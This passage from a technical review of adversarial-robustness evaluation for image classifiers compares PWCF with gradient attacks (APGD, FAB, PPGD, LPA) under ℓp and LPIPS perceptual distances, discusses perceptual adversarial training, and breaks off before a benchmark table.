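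According to the PyGRANSO change log reproduced by Safety CLI, the program responds to a numerical problem by trying a different stationarity calculation or setting the measure to infinity. An infinite value therefore means that the calculation failed and doesn't show that the image is far from stationary.

### The evidence for PWCF's tolerances

Liang and colleagues support their tolerance of $10^{-2}$ with runs on one CIFAR-10 image, using the ℓ2 distance for both the max-loss and min-radius problems. They set both tolerances to $10^{-8}$ so that the solver would run longer, and marked the iterations at which both measures had fallen below $10^{-2}$ and then $10^{-3}$. The objective improved only marginally after the first mark. They conclude that stopping at $10^{-2}$ saves time without losing much quality.

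This is reasonable evidence for that image and distance. It doesn't cover ℓ∞, where an isolated excess of 0.01 is a third of the budget instead of 2%. In the max-loss problem, the curve may also be flat simply because the attack had already reached the clipping value, so the objective could not rise further at any tolerance.

Liang and colleagues also recorded when PWCF stopped on 88 images from CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet-100, using the published tolerances and iteration limits. The stopping time varied between images, and some runs reached the iteration limit without meeting both tolerances. They call the solutions from those runs premature.

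The histograms support the claim that PWCF, unlike APGD and FAB, identifies unfinished runs. But they combine successful and failed attacks. A max-loss run that reached the limit after finding a feasible adversarial example doesn't need to continue, while continuing one that found none could still lower the robust accuracy. The histograms also don't show how many of the premature runs would have succeeded with more iterations, which an evaluator could find out by continuing them.

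### Reading and reporting the two numbers

For the max-loss problem, an evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Measure each returned image's distance from the original and check its range of values. Repair any excess and run the network again.
2. Count every feasible image that the network misclassifies as a success, whatever its stationarity measure.
3. For the remaining images, check whether both solver measures are below their tolerances, and compute the FOSC ratio where the distance allows it. Continue the runs that fail a check. For those that pass, use new starting points and a different attack.
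4. Report three shares of the test set alongside the robust accuracy: successful attacks, failed attacks that passed both tests, and failed attacks that did not.
5. State the loss and its clipping value, both tolerances, the final $\mu$, the distance within which the solver kept gradients, and the largest excess over the budget before repair.

Suppose that a network correctly classifies 91 of 100 images before the attack. Of those 91, the attack succeeds on 23, fails on 60 with both tests passed, and fails on 8 by reaching the iteration limit. The robust accuracy is at most 68%. The 8 unfinished runs are the first to check for further adversarial examples, but the other 60 images have not been proven robust either, so the upper bound includes both groups.

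For the min-radius problem, the evaluator reports the distance of each repaired adversarial image and whether the solver passed the stationarity test before the repair. Images without an adversarial example need a separate count, because leaving them out of the average radius would make the network look less robust than the results suggest.

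## Evaluating under perceptual and other non-standard distances

The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances compare images value by value, which is not how people compare them. Moving a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large ℓ2 distance, although hardly anyone would notice. A network can also resist one kind of change but fail on another. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained an ImageNet-100 network against ℓ∞ attacks. Its accuracy was 55.7% under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 4/255, but only 4.6% under StAdv, which slightly bends the image.

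Ideally, the perturbation budget would include exactly the images that a person cannot distinguish from the original. No formula describes this set, so evaluators approximate it with a perceptual distance.

### How LPIPS compares two images

The most common choice is LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. It compares the internal activations of a pretrained image network on the two images. Layer $l$ of this network has $w_l \times h_l$ locations, with several numbers, called channels, at each one. LPIPS scales the channels at each location so that their Euclidean length is 1. If $\hat g_l(x)$ stands for the scaled activations, then

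$$\phi(x) = \left( \frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1 h_1}}, \dots, \frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_L h_L}} \right), \qquad d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2.$$

Suppose a location has activations (3, 4) on the original image and (4, 3) on the perturbed one. After scaling, these are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.283 apart. If the layer has 100 locations and nothing else changes, the layer contributes 0.283/10 ≈ 0.028. A change from (3, 4) to (6, 8) contributes nothing, because both become (0.6, 0.8).

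Zhang and colleagues also weighted the channels to fit human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues omit these weights and use the five ReLU layers of AlexNet. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so two scaled vectors are at most √2 apart, and the maximum distance over five layers is √10 ≈ 3.16. The usual budget of 0.5 is about 16% of this maximum.

One can also use the network under attack to compute the distance, but then each network is evaluated under a different distance. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compute the distance with AlexNet when evaluating.

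### Why a perceptual budget is harder to handle

A single pixel is enough to show the difficulties. Let its brightness be 0.2, so that its change $t$ can range from −0.2 to 0.8, and let the distance depend on one feature made of two ReLU units:

$$d(t) = \big| \max(t, 0) - 2\max(t - 0.3, 0) \big|.$$

The distance rises to 0.3 at $t = 0.3$, falls to zero at $t = 0.6$ and rises again to 0.2 at $t = 0.8$. A budget of 0.2 therefore allows changes from −0.2 to 0.2 and from 0.4 to 0.8. The gap between these intervals makes the set non-convex. It also makes the projection jump, since the closest allowed point to 0.29 is 0.2 and the closest to 0.31 is 0.4. We can find these points by eye for one pixel, but there is no formula for the projection when the input is a 224 × 224 colour photograph, with 150,528 values, and a deep feature network computes the distance.

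The distance has kinks at 0, 0.3 and 0.6, in addition to the classifier's own kinks. As Liang and colleagues point out in *NCVX*, both the objective and the constraint are then nonsmooth and nonconvex. The normal-cone condition for stationarity assumes a convex feasible set, so it no longer applies as it stands.

A feasible image may also look different from the original. In the example, darkening the pixel leaves the distance at zero, however visible the change is. An attack with a perceptual budget can benefit from such changes because they use none of the budget.

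### PPGD, LPA and Fast-LPA

Laidlaw and colleagues designed three attacks for the max-loss problem under LPIPS.

**PPGD**, or perceptual projected gradient descent, alternates steps and projections, as PGD does. Let $g$ be the gradient of the margin loss at the current image and $J$ the matrix of slopes of the features $\phi$ with respect to the pixel values. A small change $\delta$ alters the features by about $J\delta$. PPGD therefore looks for the best step of perceptual size η:

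$$\max_\delta \; g \cdot \delta \;\; \text{subject to} \;\; \|J\delta\|_2 \le \eta, \qquad \text{with solution} \quad \delta = \eta \, \frac{(J^\top J)^{-1} g}{\|J (J^\top J)^{-1} g\|_2}.$$

Suppose an image has two pixels and the loss rises equally fast in both, so $g = (1, 1)$. Each pixel drives its own feature, with slopes of 2 and 0.5. For a perceptual step size of η = 0.1, the best step is (0.012, 0.194), so the second pixel, whose feature is less sensitive, moves 16 times as far as the first. This step raises the linearised loss by 0.206, while a step of the same perceptual size along the plain gradient raises it by only 0.097.

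For a photograph, $J^\top J$ has more than 22 billion entries, so PPGD does not compute the matrix explicitly. Instead, it approximates the step with five iterations of the conjugate gradient method, which only requires multiplying the matrix by a few vectors.

If the step takes the image outside the budget, PPGD projects it back approximately. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two methods for this: Newton's method, which follows the slope of the distance until the image is just inside the budget, and bisection, which searches the straight line back to the original image. In the one-pixel example, if the search is at $t = 0.35$, which is outside the budget, the closest allowed point is 0.4. Newton's method moves to 0.41, while bisection moves back to 0.2.

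The strength of PPGD depends a good deal on whether it uses bisection or Newton's method. On an adversarially trained ImageNet-100 network, with AlexNet used for the distance, PPGD left an accuracy of 45.2% with bisection and 28.7% with Newton's method. When the attacked network itself was used for the distance, bisection gave the stronger attack, leaving 43.3% accuracy compared with 49.7% for Newton's method.

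**LPA**, the Lagrangian perceptual attack, replaces the budget with a penalty and maximises

$$\ell(x') - \lambda \max\big(0, \; d(x, x') - \varepsilon\big).$$

This is PWCF's penalty function in another form, with $\lambda = 1/\mu$. PWCF adjusts the weight as it runs, while LPA searches a short list of values:

1. Add slight random noise to the original image and set λ to 0.01.
2. Take a fixed number of gradient steps, 40 in the published tests. Their perceptual length shrinks from ε to ε/10.
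3. If the image is outside the budget, multiply λ by 10. Repeat from step 2 until there have been five rounds.
4. If the last image is still outside the budget, project it.

In the earlier one-pixel problem with loss $3t$ and a budget of $t \le 0.1$, the penalty outweighs the loss only if λ is above 3. LPA would exceed the budget with its first three values of λ (0.01, 0.1 and 1) and return to the edge of the budget when λ reaches 10.

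**Fast-LPA** runs a single round, increasing λ from 1 to 10, and omits the projection. In the same problem, λ passes 3 about halfway through the run, which leaves time for the image to return to the budget. An image that needs a λ well above 10 is likely to end outside it. Laidlaw and colleagues built Fast-LPA for training, where occasionally exceeding the budget does little harm, and warn against using it for evaluation.

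The attacks also differ in how much computation they need. With 40 steps and a separate AlexNet, LPA needs 612 forward and 412 backward passes through the networks per image, and Fast-LPA needs 121 and 81. PPGD with bisection needs 800 of each, mostly for the approximate steps and projections.

### The distance as an ordinary constraint in PWCF

To use PWCF with a perceptual distance, the user adds the constraint $d(x, x') - 0.5 \le 0$, which the solver handles in the same way as an ℓ2 budget. This requires neither a projection nor a formula for the best perceptual step. For the min-radius problem, the distance becomes the objective. Liang and colleagues knew of no earlier work that solved this problem under a perceptual distance.

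The formulation leaves a general distance unfolded. Unlike a folded budget, an unfolded distance usually has a non-zero slope inside the allowed set, which helps the solver predict when a step will leave the set.

The solver certificate is weaker evidence here than with a convex budget. Suppose the pixel's allowed changes $t$ run from −0.2 to 0.2 and from 0.4 to 0.8, and the loss is $3t$. A search that starts at zero can stop at 0.2 and pass both tests, because every small move from there either lowers the loss or breaks the constraint. The maximum is at 0.8. With a convex budget and this loss, every stationary point would be a global maximum.

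### The comparison on ImageNet-100

Liang and colleagues ran PWCF and the three older attacks on all 5,000 validation images of ImageNet-100, with a budget of 0.5. Laidlaw and colleagues had trained the network on perceptual attacks. In the table, feasible success is the share of all images for which the method returned an adversarial example within the budget.

| Method | Outside budget, margin loss | Feasible success, margin loss | Outside budget, cross-entropy | Feasible success, cross-entropy |
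|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCF | 0% | 100% | 0.62% | 93.6% |
| LPA | 0% | 97.0% | 0% | 80.5% |
| Fast-LPA | 41.6% | 56.8% | 73.8% | 3.54% |
| PPGD | 0% | 38.5% | 5.44% | 25.5% |

With the margin loss, PWCF found an adversarial example within the budget for every image, so the true robust accuracy is zero and every miss in the table is a failure of the method. LPA missed about 150 images. With cross-entropy, even PWCF missed 6.4% of the images, so changing PWCF's loss made more difference than switching between PWCF and LPA did under the margin loss.

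Fast-LPA's solutions often exceeded the distance budget. With the margin loss, 58.4% were feasible, and nearly all of those fooled the network. A final projection might have brought many of the others within the budget, but Fast-LPA omits this step by design, so we can infer little about penalty methods in general from its results.

The PPGD row is hard to reconcile with the original results. The error rate in the table is 38.5%, but Laidlaw and colleagues report an accuracy of 31.1%, or an error rate of 68.9%, for what appears to be the same network and budget. Their error rate for LPA, 98.4%, is close to the 97.0% in the table. Loss clipping could explain the difference for PPGD. Liang and colleagues appear to have clipped the losses for every method, and this leaves PPGD with no gradient to follow once the margin exceeds 0.01. If a projection then restores the correct prediction, PPGD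 has made no progress in that step. A different choice of projection could also be the cause. In either case, the comparison with LPA is more informative.

### How loose a budget of 0.5 is

Liang and colleagues also used PWCF to estimate the perceptual radius of 85 ImageNet-100 images. Every estimate was far below 0.5, so an attack with a budget of 0.5 needs to find only one of many adversarial examples.

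A test with a loose budget can still expose a method that fails on an easy problem. It cannot show which method would find more adversarial examples at a tight budget, where few exist. It also cannot rank networks, because a good attack brings the accuracy of all of them close to zero. A budget near the median estimated radius would be a harder test, as would a comparison of the radii that different methods find.

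Liang and colleagues also conclude that 0.5 is too large to be a reasonable budget. The small radii do not establish this, since a fragile network has small radii under any sensible distance. Whether a budget is reasonable depends on what people can see, which Laidlaw and colleagues tested. They showed each participant an original image and its attacked version in random order, each for one second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between. The participant then said whether the images were the same or different.

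| Attack | Budget | Pairs judged different |
|---|---|---|
| None (identical images) | | 4.1% |
| ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 11% |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 39% |
| PPGD | 0.5 | 9% |
| LPA | 0.25 | 14% |
| LPA | 0.5 | 27% |
| LPA | 1 | 45% |

At a budget of 0.5, participants noticed the LPA changes in about a quarter of the pairs, so calling them imperceptible is an overstatement. They noticed ℓ∞ changes at 8/255, a common standard on CIFAR-10, more often, but the comparison is rough because this study used larger ImageNet-100 images. A budget of 0.25 would be a better compromise, since LPA still caused errors on 76.5% of the images and fewer people noticed the changes.

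The study also measured how well LPIPS agrees with human judgments. Across the attacks and budgets, the correlation between the average AlexNet distance and the share of pairs judged different was 0.94. This is strong evidence that LPIPS ranks kinds of attack correctly, but weaker evidence about any single image, because averages can hide cases where an attack makes changes that LPIPS underrates. For example, PPGD and LPA had the same budget of 0.5, but participants noticed LPA's changes three times as often. PPGD may have used less of its budget, or LPA may have made changes that LPIPS underrates.

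### Checks with ℓ1.5 and ℓ8

PWCF also accepts distances from the same family as ℓ1 and ℓ2 that lack a simple projection:

$$\|\delta\|_{1.5} = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^{1.5}\Big)^{1/1.5}, \qquad \|\delta\|_8 = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^8\Big)^{1/8}.$$

In their first runs, in 2022, Liang and colleagues reached a 100% success rate under both, but they had not tried to choose sensible budgets. In 2023 they had no rival method to compare against, so they checked PWCF against itself.

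They first estimated the radii of 60 CIFAR-10 images under the ℓ1.5, ℓ2 and ℓ8 distances. For any perturbation, the ℓ1.5 distance is at least the ℓ2 distance, which is at least the ℓ8 distance, so the true radii have the same order. The estimates had this order on every image. This is a weak check, since estimates that were all 50% too large would also pass.

Next, they solved the max-loss problem with a separate budget for each image, at 0.8 and 1.2 times its estimated radius. If the estimates were exact and the solver never failed, no attack would succeed at the smaller budget and every attack would succeed at the larger one.

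| Distance | Robust accuracy at 0.8 × radius | Robust accuracy at 1.2 × radius |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 100% | 0% |
| ℓ1.5 | 98.33% | 13% |
| ℓ8 | 93.33% | 1% |

The percentages at the smaller budget correspond to one success in 60 for ℓ1.5 and four in 60 for ℓ8. Each success means that the estimated radius was at least 25% too large. At the larger budget, the min-radius run had already found an adversarial example well within the budget, so each failure means that the max-loss run missed an example that exists. This happened for about eight images under ℓ1.5, and an evaluator who ran only the max-loss problem would have counted them as robust.

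For ℓ8, some of the four successes may come from perturbations slightly over the budget, because the tolerance on the constraint violation is 0.01. The ℓ∞ radii that Liang and colleagues found for this network had a median of about 0.025. A perturbation of 3,072 values has an ℓ8 distance at most 2.7 times its ℓ∞ distance, so the median ℓ8 radius is at most about 0.07. Cutting that radius by 20% lowers the budget by at most 0.014, and the tolerance may offset most of this reduction. The ℓ1.5 radii are much larger, so the tolerance hardly matters there.

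The check could also miss estimates that are too large, because PWCF computed both the radii and the attacks used to check them. If its searches keep missing the same nearby adversarial example, the estimated radius is too large and the attack at 0.8 times that radius also fails.

### Fooling the distance itself

LPIPS computes distances with a neural network, so small perturbations can distort its output as they do a classifier's. It may assign a large distance to two images that look alike. Some invisible changes then fall outside the attack budget, which makes the network being evaluated seem more robust than it is. LPIPS may also assign a small distance to images that look different, so that the evaluator counts visible changes as valid attacks.

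Most of the evidence concerns cases where a metric overstates the distance between images. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used 12,227 sets of a reference image and two distorted versions, for which all human judges had agreed on the version closer to the reference. They perturbed that version until the metric ranked it as farther from the reference than the other. All the metrics they studied, old and new, were vulnerable to FGSM, PGD and a single-pixel attack. Perturbations they computed on LPIPS, without using the internal workings of other metrics, also reversed those metrics' rankings.

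Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, maximised the LPIPS distance directly. With ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.05, they pushed it above 0.5 on nearly all ImageNet-100 validation images. They describe such changes as nearly imperceptible, but 0.05 is about 13 brightness steps. Participants in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues noticed 39% of ℓ∞ attacks at 8 steps, so some of the large LPIPS distances may reflect changes that people can see.

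The proposed replacement, R-LPIPS, keeps the structure of LPIPS but learns the channel weights by adversarial training, in which an attack perturbs one of the images while the weights adapt to human judgements. The table gives the agreement with human choices on distortions produced by convolutional networks. The attack perturbs one of the two distorted images by up to 8/255.

| Metric | No attack | Under attack |
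|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 83.5% | 68.4% |
| R-LPIPS | 83.0% | 74.8% |

R-LPIPS did better than LPIPS in 17 of the 18 combinations of six kinds of distortion and three ways of placing the ℓ∞ attack, with a modest average gain of about three points. An older proposal, E-LPIPS, averages LPIPS over random transformations of the images. Ghazanfari and colleagues doubt that it is robust, because averaging over several models has often failed as a defence for classifiers.

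None of these experiments tests whether an attack on a classifier can make visible changes while the distance stays small. Testing this requires human judgements of the attacked images, as in the study of LPA. An evaluator who uses R-LPIPS as a budget would have to repeat that study, because a value of 0.5 in R-LPIPS does not mean the same thing as 0.5 in LPIPS.

### Does perceptual adversarial training protect against unseen attacks?

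Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains a network on images from Fast-LPA. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the perceptual budget contains nearly all the narrower kinds of imperceptible change, so a network that resists changes within that budget should also resist attacks it wasn't trained on. They tested this on ImageNet-100 with five attacks: ℓ∞, ℓ2, StAdv, one that alters the image's JPEG coefficients and one that shifts its colours. The last column counts an image only if the network withstood all five.

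| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | StAdv | Colour | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attacks | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| ℓ2 attacks | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| PAT, distance from AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% |
| PAT, distance from the network itself | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

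On CIFAR-10, PAT also beat training on several attacks at once. The best network trained that way withstood all the test attacks on 21.4% of the images. PAT with AlexNet reached 27.8% in a quarter of the training time, but its accuracy without an attack was 71.6%, compared with 84.0% for the other network. Part of PAT's advantage comes from training on larger perturbations. A network trained on StAdv had an accuracy of 53.9% under that attack, below PAT's 64.5%, but doubling the StAdv budget in training raised the network's accuracy to 76.1%.

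Liang and colleagues dispute that this protection extends to new kinds of perturbation. They measured how evenly a perturbation spreads over the image by dividing its ℓ1 size by its ℓ2 size, and found that LPA's perturbations resemble those of an ordinary ℓ2 attack. They suggest this is why PAT and ℓ2 training give comparable results. This fits the table's results for the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and JPEG attacks, where the ℓ2 network and the PAT network with AlexNet are within a point of each other, but not those for StAdv and colour changes, where PAT is ahead by 16 and 10 points. They also found that the perturbations change with the solver used, and with whether the distance between features is ℓ1 or ℓ2, which is a good reason to expect gaps in what PAT covers.

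Their most striking result comes from APGD in ℓ1. At a budget of 1,200, the ℓ2 network and the PAT network with AlexNet both had a robust accuracy of 0%. However, their own estimate of this PAT network's average ℓ1 radius is about 408, so the budget was nearly three times what was needed to fool it on a typical image. The result shows that PAT gives no protection at that distance, but it can't show whether one network is more robust than the other because both scored 0%.

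The result counts against Laidlaw and colleagues' claim only if people would overlook the changes. An ℓ1 change of 1,200 spread evenly over a 224 × 224-pixel photograph shifts each colour value by about two brightness steps, which is hard to see. But an ℓ1 attack can also use the whole budget to switch 1,200 values, fewer than 1% of the total, each from its minimum to its maximum. The ℓ2 size is then about 35, more than seven times the ℓ2 budget of 4.7 in the table above, and the speckles would probably be visible. The human study did not include ℓ1 attacks.

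The same experiment shows a weakness in the early version of PWCF. In 2022, that version fooled what appears to be the same PAT network on only 49.7% of images at an ℓ1 budget of 2,400. Any adversarial example within a smaller budget is also within a larger one, so that run must have missed adversarial examples on about half of the images.

Ghazanfari and colleagues also attacked PAT, using R-LPIPS in place of LPIPS. On CIFAR-10, this change lowered the accuracy of the PAT network with AlexNet from 9.8% to 0.2% under LPA and from 26.6% to 4.3% under PPGD. The nominal budget was 0.5 for both distances, but R-LPIPS assigns much smaller values to small pixel changes, so the same budget may permit larger perturbations. They show examples in which the changes are hard to see, but they did not study how often people notice them. Setting the R-LPIPS and ℓ1 budgets so that people notice the changes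 in about 27% of pairs, as they do for LPA with LPIPS at 0.5, would allow a fair test of PAT against both attacks.

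## The two kinds of method compared on the same models

Gradient attacks and PWCF can be run on the same networks with the same budgets under the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances. Liang and colleagues ran APGD and PWCF on the max-loss problem in five such settings. They ran each method separately with the cross-entropy and margin losses, and an image counts as robust in the table only if it survived both.

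| Images, distance and budget | No attack | APGD | PWCF | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1, 12 | 73.29% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 94.61% | 80.92% | 80.87% | 80.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 0.03 | 90.81% | 67.33% | 68.17% | 67.26% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ2, 4.7 | 75.04% | 40.86% | 40.60% | 40.46% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞, 0.016 | 75.04% | 45.20% | 47.72% | 45.12% |

Each CIFAR-10 network was adversarially trained under the distance listed in its row. The ImageNet-100 network is the PAT network with AlexNet from the perceptual tests.

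PWCF was slightly stronger in ℓ2, by 0.05 and 0.26 points, and APGD was stronger in ℓ∞, by 0.84 and 2.52 points. The ℓ1 row doesn't show which is stronger, because both methods fooled the network on practically every image.

### Counting the images that only one method fools

The table below gives the gains from combining the methods as numbers of images, which are easier to judge. The ImageNet-100 validation set has 5,000 images, and the counts assume that the CIFAR-10 rows cover all 10,000 test images. For comparison, the second column gives the gain from adding a second loss to APGD's better single run.

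| Setting | Second loss added to APGD | PWCF added to APGD | APGD added to PWCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 14 | 15 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 38 | 7 | 91 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ2 | 79 | 20 | 7 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞ | 79 | 4 | 130 |

PWCF found adversarial examples that APGD had missed in four of the five settings, so the methods complement each other. But in three of those four, running APGD with a second loss had already found adversarial examples for several times as many additional images as PWCF then did. An evaluator with limited time should therefore change APGD's loss before trying another solver.

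These small gains may not all come from the difference between the solvers. APGD starts from random points, so another APGD run might also have fooled the model on some of the 7 extra images in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ test. A fair control would give APGD as much extra computing time as PWCF used, but Liang and colleagues do not report one.

The two papers by Liang and colleagues suggest how much such results can vary. In the 2022 test, PWCF with the margin loss was weaker, but the two methods together left the CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ∞ robust accuracy of 67.1%, slightly lower than the 67.26% of 2023. On ImageNet-100 in ℓ∞, the result for APGD with cross-entropy fell from 48.0% to 46.78% between the papers, a change of about 60 images. Different settings or random starts could explain these changes, and either is a reason to give little weight to a gain of 4 or 7 images.

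### PWCF's failure with cross-entropy

PWCF has a serious weakness that does not show up in the combined figures. With cross-entropy alone, its ℓ∞ attack fooled the CIFAR-10 network on 210 of the 9,081 images it had classified correctly, while APGD fooled it on 2,137. This left robust accuracies of 88.71% and 69.44%, respectively. On ImageNet-100 in ℓ∞, PWCF fooled 56 of 3,752 images and APGD 1,413. PWCF was also weaker in ℓ1, leaving a robust accuracy of 17.93%, compared with 0.97% for APGD.

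Liang and colleagues blame the growing gradient of cross-entropy, but this can't be the whole explanation. The gradient grows in the same way in ℓ2, where PWCF with cross-entropy came within 0.2 points of APGD on both networks. The 2022 results also fit this explanation poorly. The lower limit on cross-entropy in the 2023 version should have kept the objective from outweighing the constraints, but PWCF's ℓ∞ result worsened from 56.6% to 73.92% on ImageNet-100, and its CIFAR-10 result worsened too. However, the two versions differed in other ways.

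Liang and colleagues do not report the stationarity measure or the constraint violation for these runs, so it is unclear whether the solver's certificate detected the failure. If the objective outweighed the constraints, many of the returned images should be over the budget, and the constraint violation would reveal the failure. But if the solver lowered the objective's weight μ too far, it could have stopped at a feasible image with a small stationarity measure, which would pass both tests.

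The perceptual test with the same loss gives some reason for concern. PWCF failed on 6.4% of the images, but only 0.62% of its solutions exceeded the budget, so the constraint violation could not have revealed most of the failures, though the stationarity measure might have. Publishing both measures for the failed ℓ∞ runs would test the certificate well, because APGD's results prove that adversarial examples existed for most of the images on which APGD succeeded and PWCF failed.

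### Comparison with the full AutoAttack ensemble

APGD with two losses is only part of AutoAttack. The table of robust accuracies omits the targeted DLR attack, whose results came closest to the full ensemble's in Croce and Hein's tests. Liang and colleagues also ran Square Attack, which gave a robust accuracy of 71.6% on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, but they did not include it in the combined figure. The standard ensemble might therefore also have succeeded on some of the images that PWCF added.

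AutoAttack has been run on what appears to be the same ℓ∞ network, a large convolutional model by Gowal and colleagues from 2020. The network's download page, *adversarial robustness*, lists a robust accuracy of 65.88%, 1.38 points below the combined result of APGD and PWCF. That test used a larger budget, 8/255 (about 0.0314) instead of 0.03. Between budgets of zero and 0.03, the combined robust accuracy falls by about 0.8 points for each 0.001 of budget. At that rate, the larger budget would account for about 1.1 of the 1.38 points.

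The clean accuracies also differ, at 91.10% on the download page and 90.81% in the paper by Liang and colleagues. The same network should have the same clean accuracy on the same test images, so the two set-ups differed in some other way too. The published figure therefore doesn't show whether PWCF would add anything to AutoAttack.

The networks are also no longer the most robust available. In April 2026, the top network on RobustBench's ℓ∞ leaderboard for CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The second-ranked network adds an operation that makes the internal features of an adversarially trained model sparser. Standard AutoAttack left it with a robust accuracy of 75.28%, but APGD with an approximate gradient for the added operation lowered this to 73.10%. The adapted attack succeeded on 218 more images, while PWCF added only 7 on the older network. For an unusual defence, adapting the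 attack is therefore likely to succeed on more images than adding a general solver.

### Why different solvers find different perturbations

Liang and colleagues recommend combining solvers because different solvers tend to find different kinds of perturbation. They again compare perturbations by the ratio of ℓ1 size to ℓ2 size. If a perturbation changes $k$ values by the same amount, this ratio is $\sqrt{k}$, so it is 1 when only one value changes and 388 when every value of a 224 × 224 colour photograph changes equally.

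They computed this ratio for 500 ImageNet-100 images, using a network without adversarial training so that every attack succeeded. The choice of distance had the largest effect, making perturbations sparse under ℓ1 and dense under ℓ∞. But even with the same distance and loss, PWCF's ratios varied more from image to image than APGD's. In the min-radius problem, they also varied more than FAB's.

The loss also affected the pattern, especially for PWCF. In *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues found that cross-entropy concentrated PWCF's ℓ1 changes to a picture of a fish closer to zero than the margin loss did. The longer paper reports the opposite for the same picture in ℓ2.

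A max-loss problem can have many solutions when the budget is larger than the radius. The linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and a margin of 0.6 has an ℓ1 radius of 0.15. With a budget of 0.3, both of the following changes produce a mistake:

| Change to the two numbers | Margin loss | ℓ1 size divided by ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|
| (0, −0.30) | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| (−0.15, −0.15) | 0.45 | 1.41 |

An attack that maximises the ordinary margin loss moves towards the first change. PWCF clips this loss at 0.01, which makes the two changes equally good, so it can stop at either. Clipping probably contributes to the variety of PWCF's solutions, but it cannot explain the variety in the min-radius problem, where PWCF does not clip a loss.

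From these patterns, Liang and colleagues conclude that measuring robust accuracy reliably requires as many solvers as possible. They also cite Carlini and colleagues' remark that the diversity of solvers matters more than the strength of the best one. The results partly support this. Outside the ℓ1 setting, the four runs of APGD and PWCF together fooled between 25 and 99 more images than the best single run. AutoAttack's own results also partly support it.

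However, two solvers can find perturbations with very different patterns and still succeed on exactly the same images, in which case combining them gains nothing. Liang and colleagues also measured the patterns on a network that every attack could fool, while the gains from combining solvers come from adversarially trained networks. To link the patterns to the gains, one would have to check whether the perturbations are unusually sparse or dense on the images where only PWCF succeeds.

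They also suggest that there may be infinitely many patterns, and that this could put the true robust accuracy out of reach. The number of patterns is not itself an obstacle, because an evaluator needs only one adversarial example per image. Finding that example can still be hard, as the earlier hardness results show.

### Robustness radii found by PWCF and FAB

For the min-radius problem, Liang and colleagues compared PWCF with FAB on 88 CIFAR-10 images and about as many from ImageNet-100. Both networks were trained with perceptual adversarial training. Smaller estimates are better. The last column gives the standard error of the mean difference, computed from the reported spread of the per-image differences.

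| Images and distance | FAB, mean radius | PWCF, mean radius | Mean difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 13.92 | 12.02 | −1.89 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 1.02 | 1.00 | −0.019 | 0.027 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ1 | 435.4 | 408.1 | −27.3 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ2 | 6.75 | 6.71 | −0.042 | 0.08 |

PWCF's lead in ℓ1 is more than three standard errors on both datasets, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The tolerance on the distance constraint cannot explain it either, because its effect is at most 0.55 on CIFAR-10 and about 3.9 on ImageNet-100.

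PWCF and FAB are best treated as tied in ℓ2. Liang and colleagues say that PWCF is also better on average there, but the differences are smaller than their standard errors, and on ImageNet-100 FAB has the better median radius, at 6.81 compared with 6.88 for PWCF.

The reported ℓ∞ values are inconsistent, so they cannot support a conclusion about this norm. On CIFAR-10, both methods have a mean radius of 0.0298, but the reported mean difference between them is 0.0008.

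The two methods also differ more on individual images than their averages suggest. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, the difference between the radii they find has a standard deviation of 0.25, about a quarter of the mean radius. An evaluator who runs both should keep the smaller valid radius for each image.

### How APGD and FAB rank in a larger benchmark

The ℓ1 result is less impressive because FAB is not the strongest alternative. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and some of them on four ImageNet networks, but did not include PWCF. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

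The comparison includes attacks with a fixed budget, such as APGD, by using a search to find the smallest budget at which each attack succeeds. The search doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success until it has a lower and an upper limit, then repeatedly tests the midpoint. It takes ten steps in all.

Their score compares an attack with the best result that any attack in the benchmark found for each image. Let $A$ be the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget for one attack, and $A^*$ the area for the best results combined. If $\rho$ is the clean accuracy and $\varepsilon_0$ the budget at which the combined attacks fool every image, then

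$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*},$$

with both areas measured from 0 to $\varepsilon_0$. Suppose the best radii for two images are 0.2 and 0.4, and an attack finds 0.3 and 0.4. Then $\varepsilon_0 = 0.4$, $A^* = 0.3$ and $A = 0.35$, so the attack scores 0.05/0.10, or 50%.

The table gives the scores of the original implementations of APGD and FAB on the five CIFAR-10 networks.

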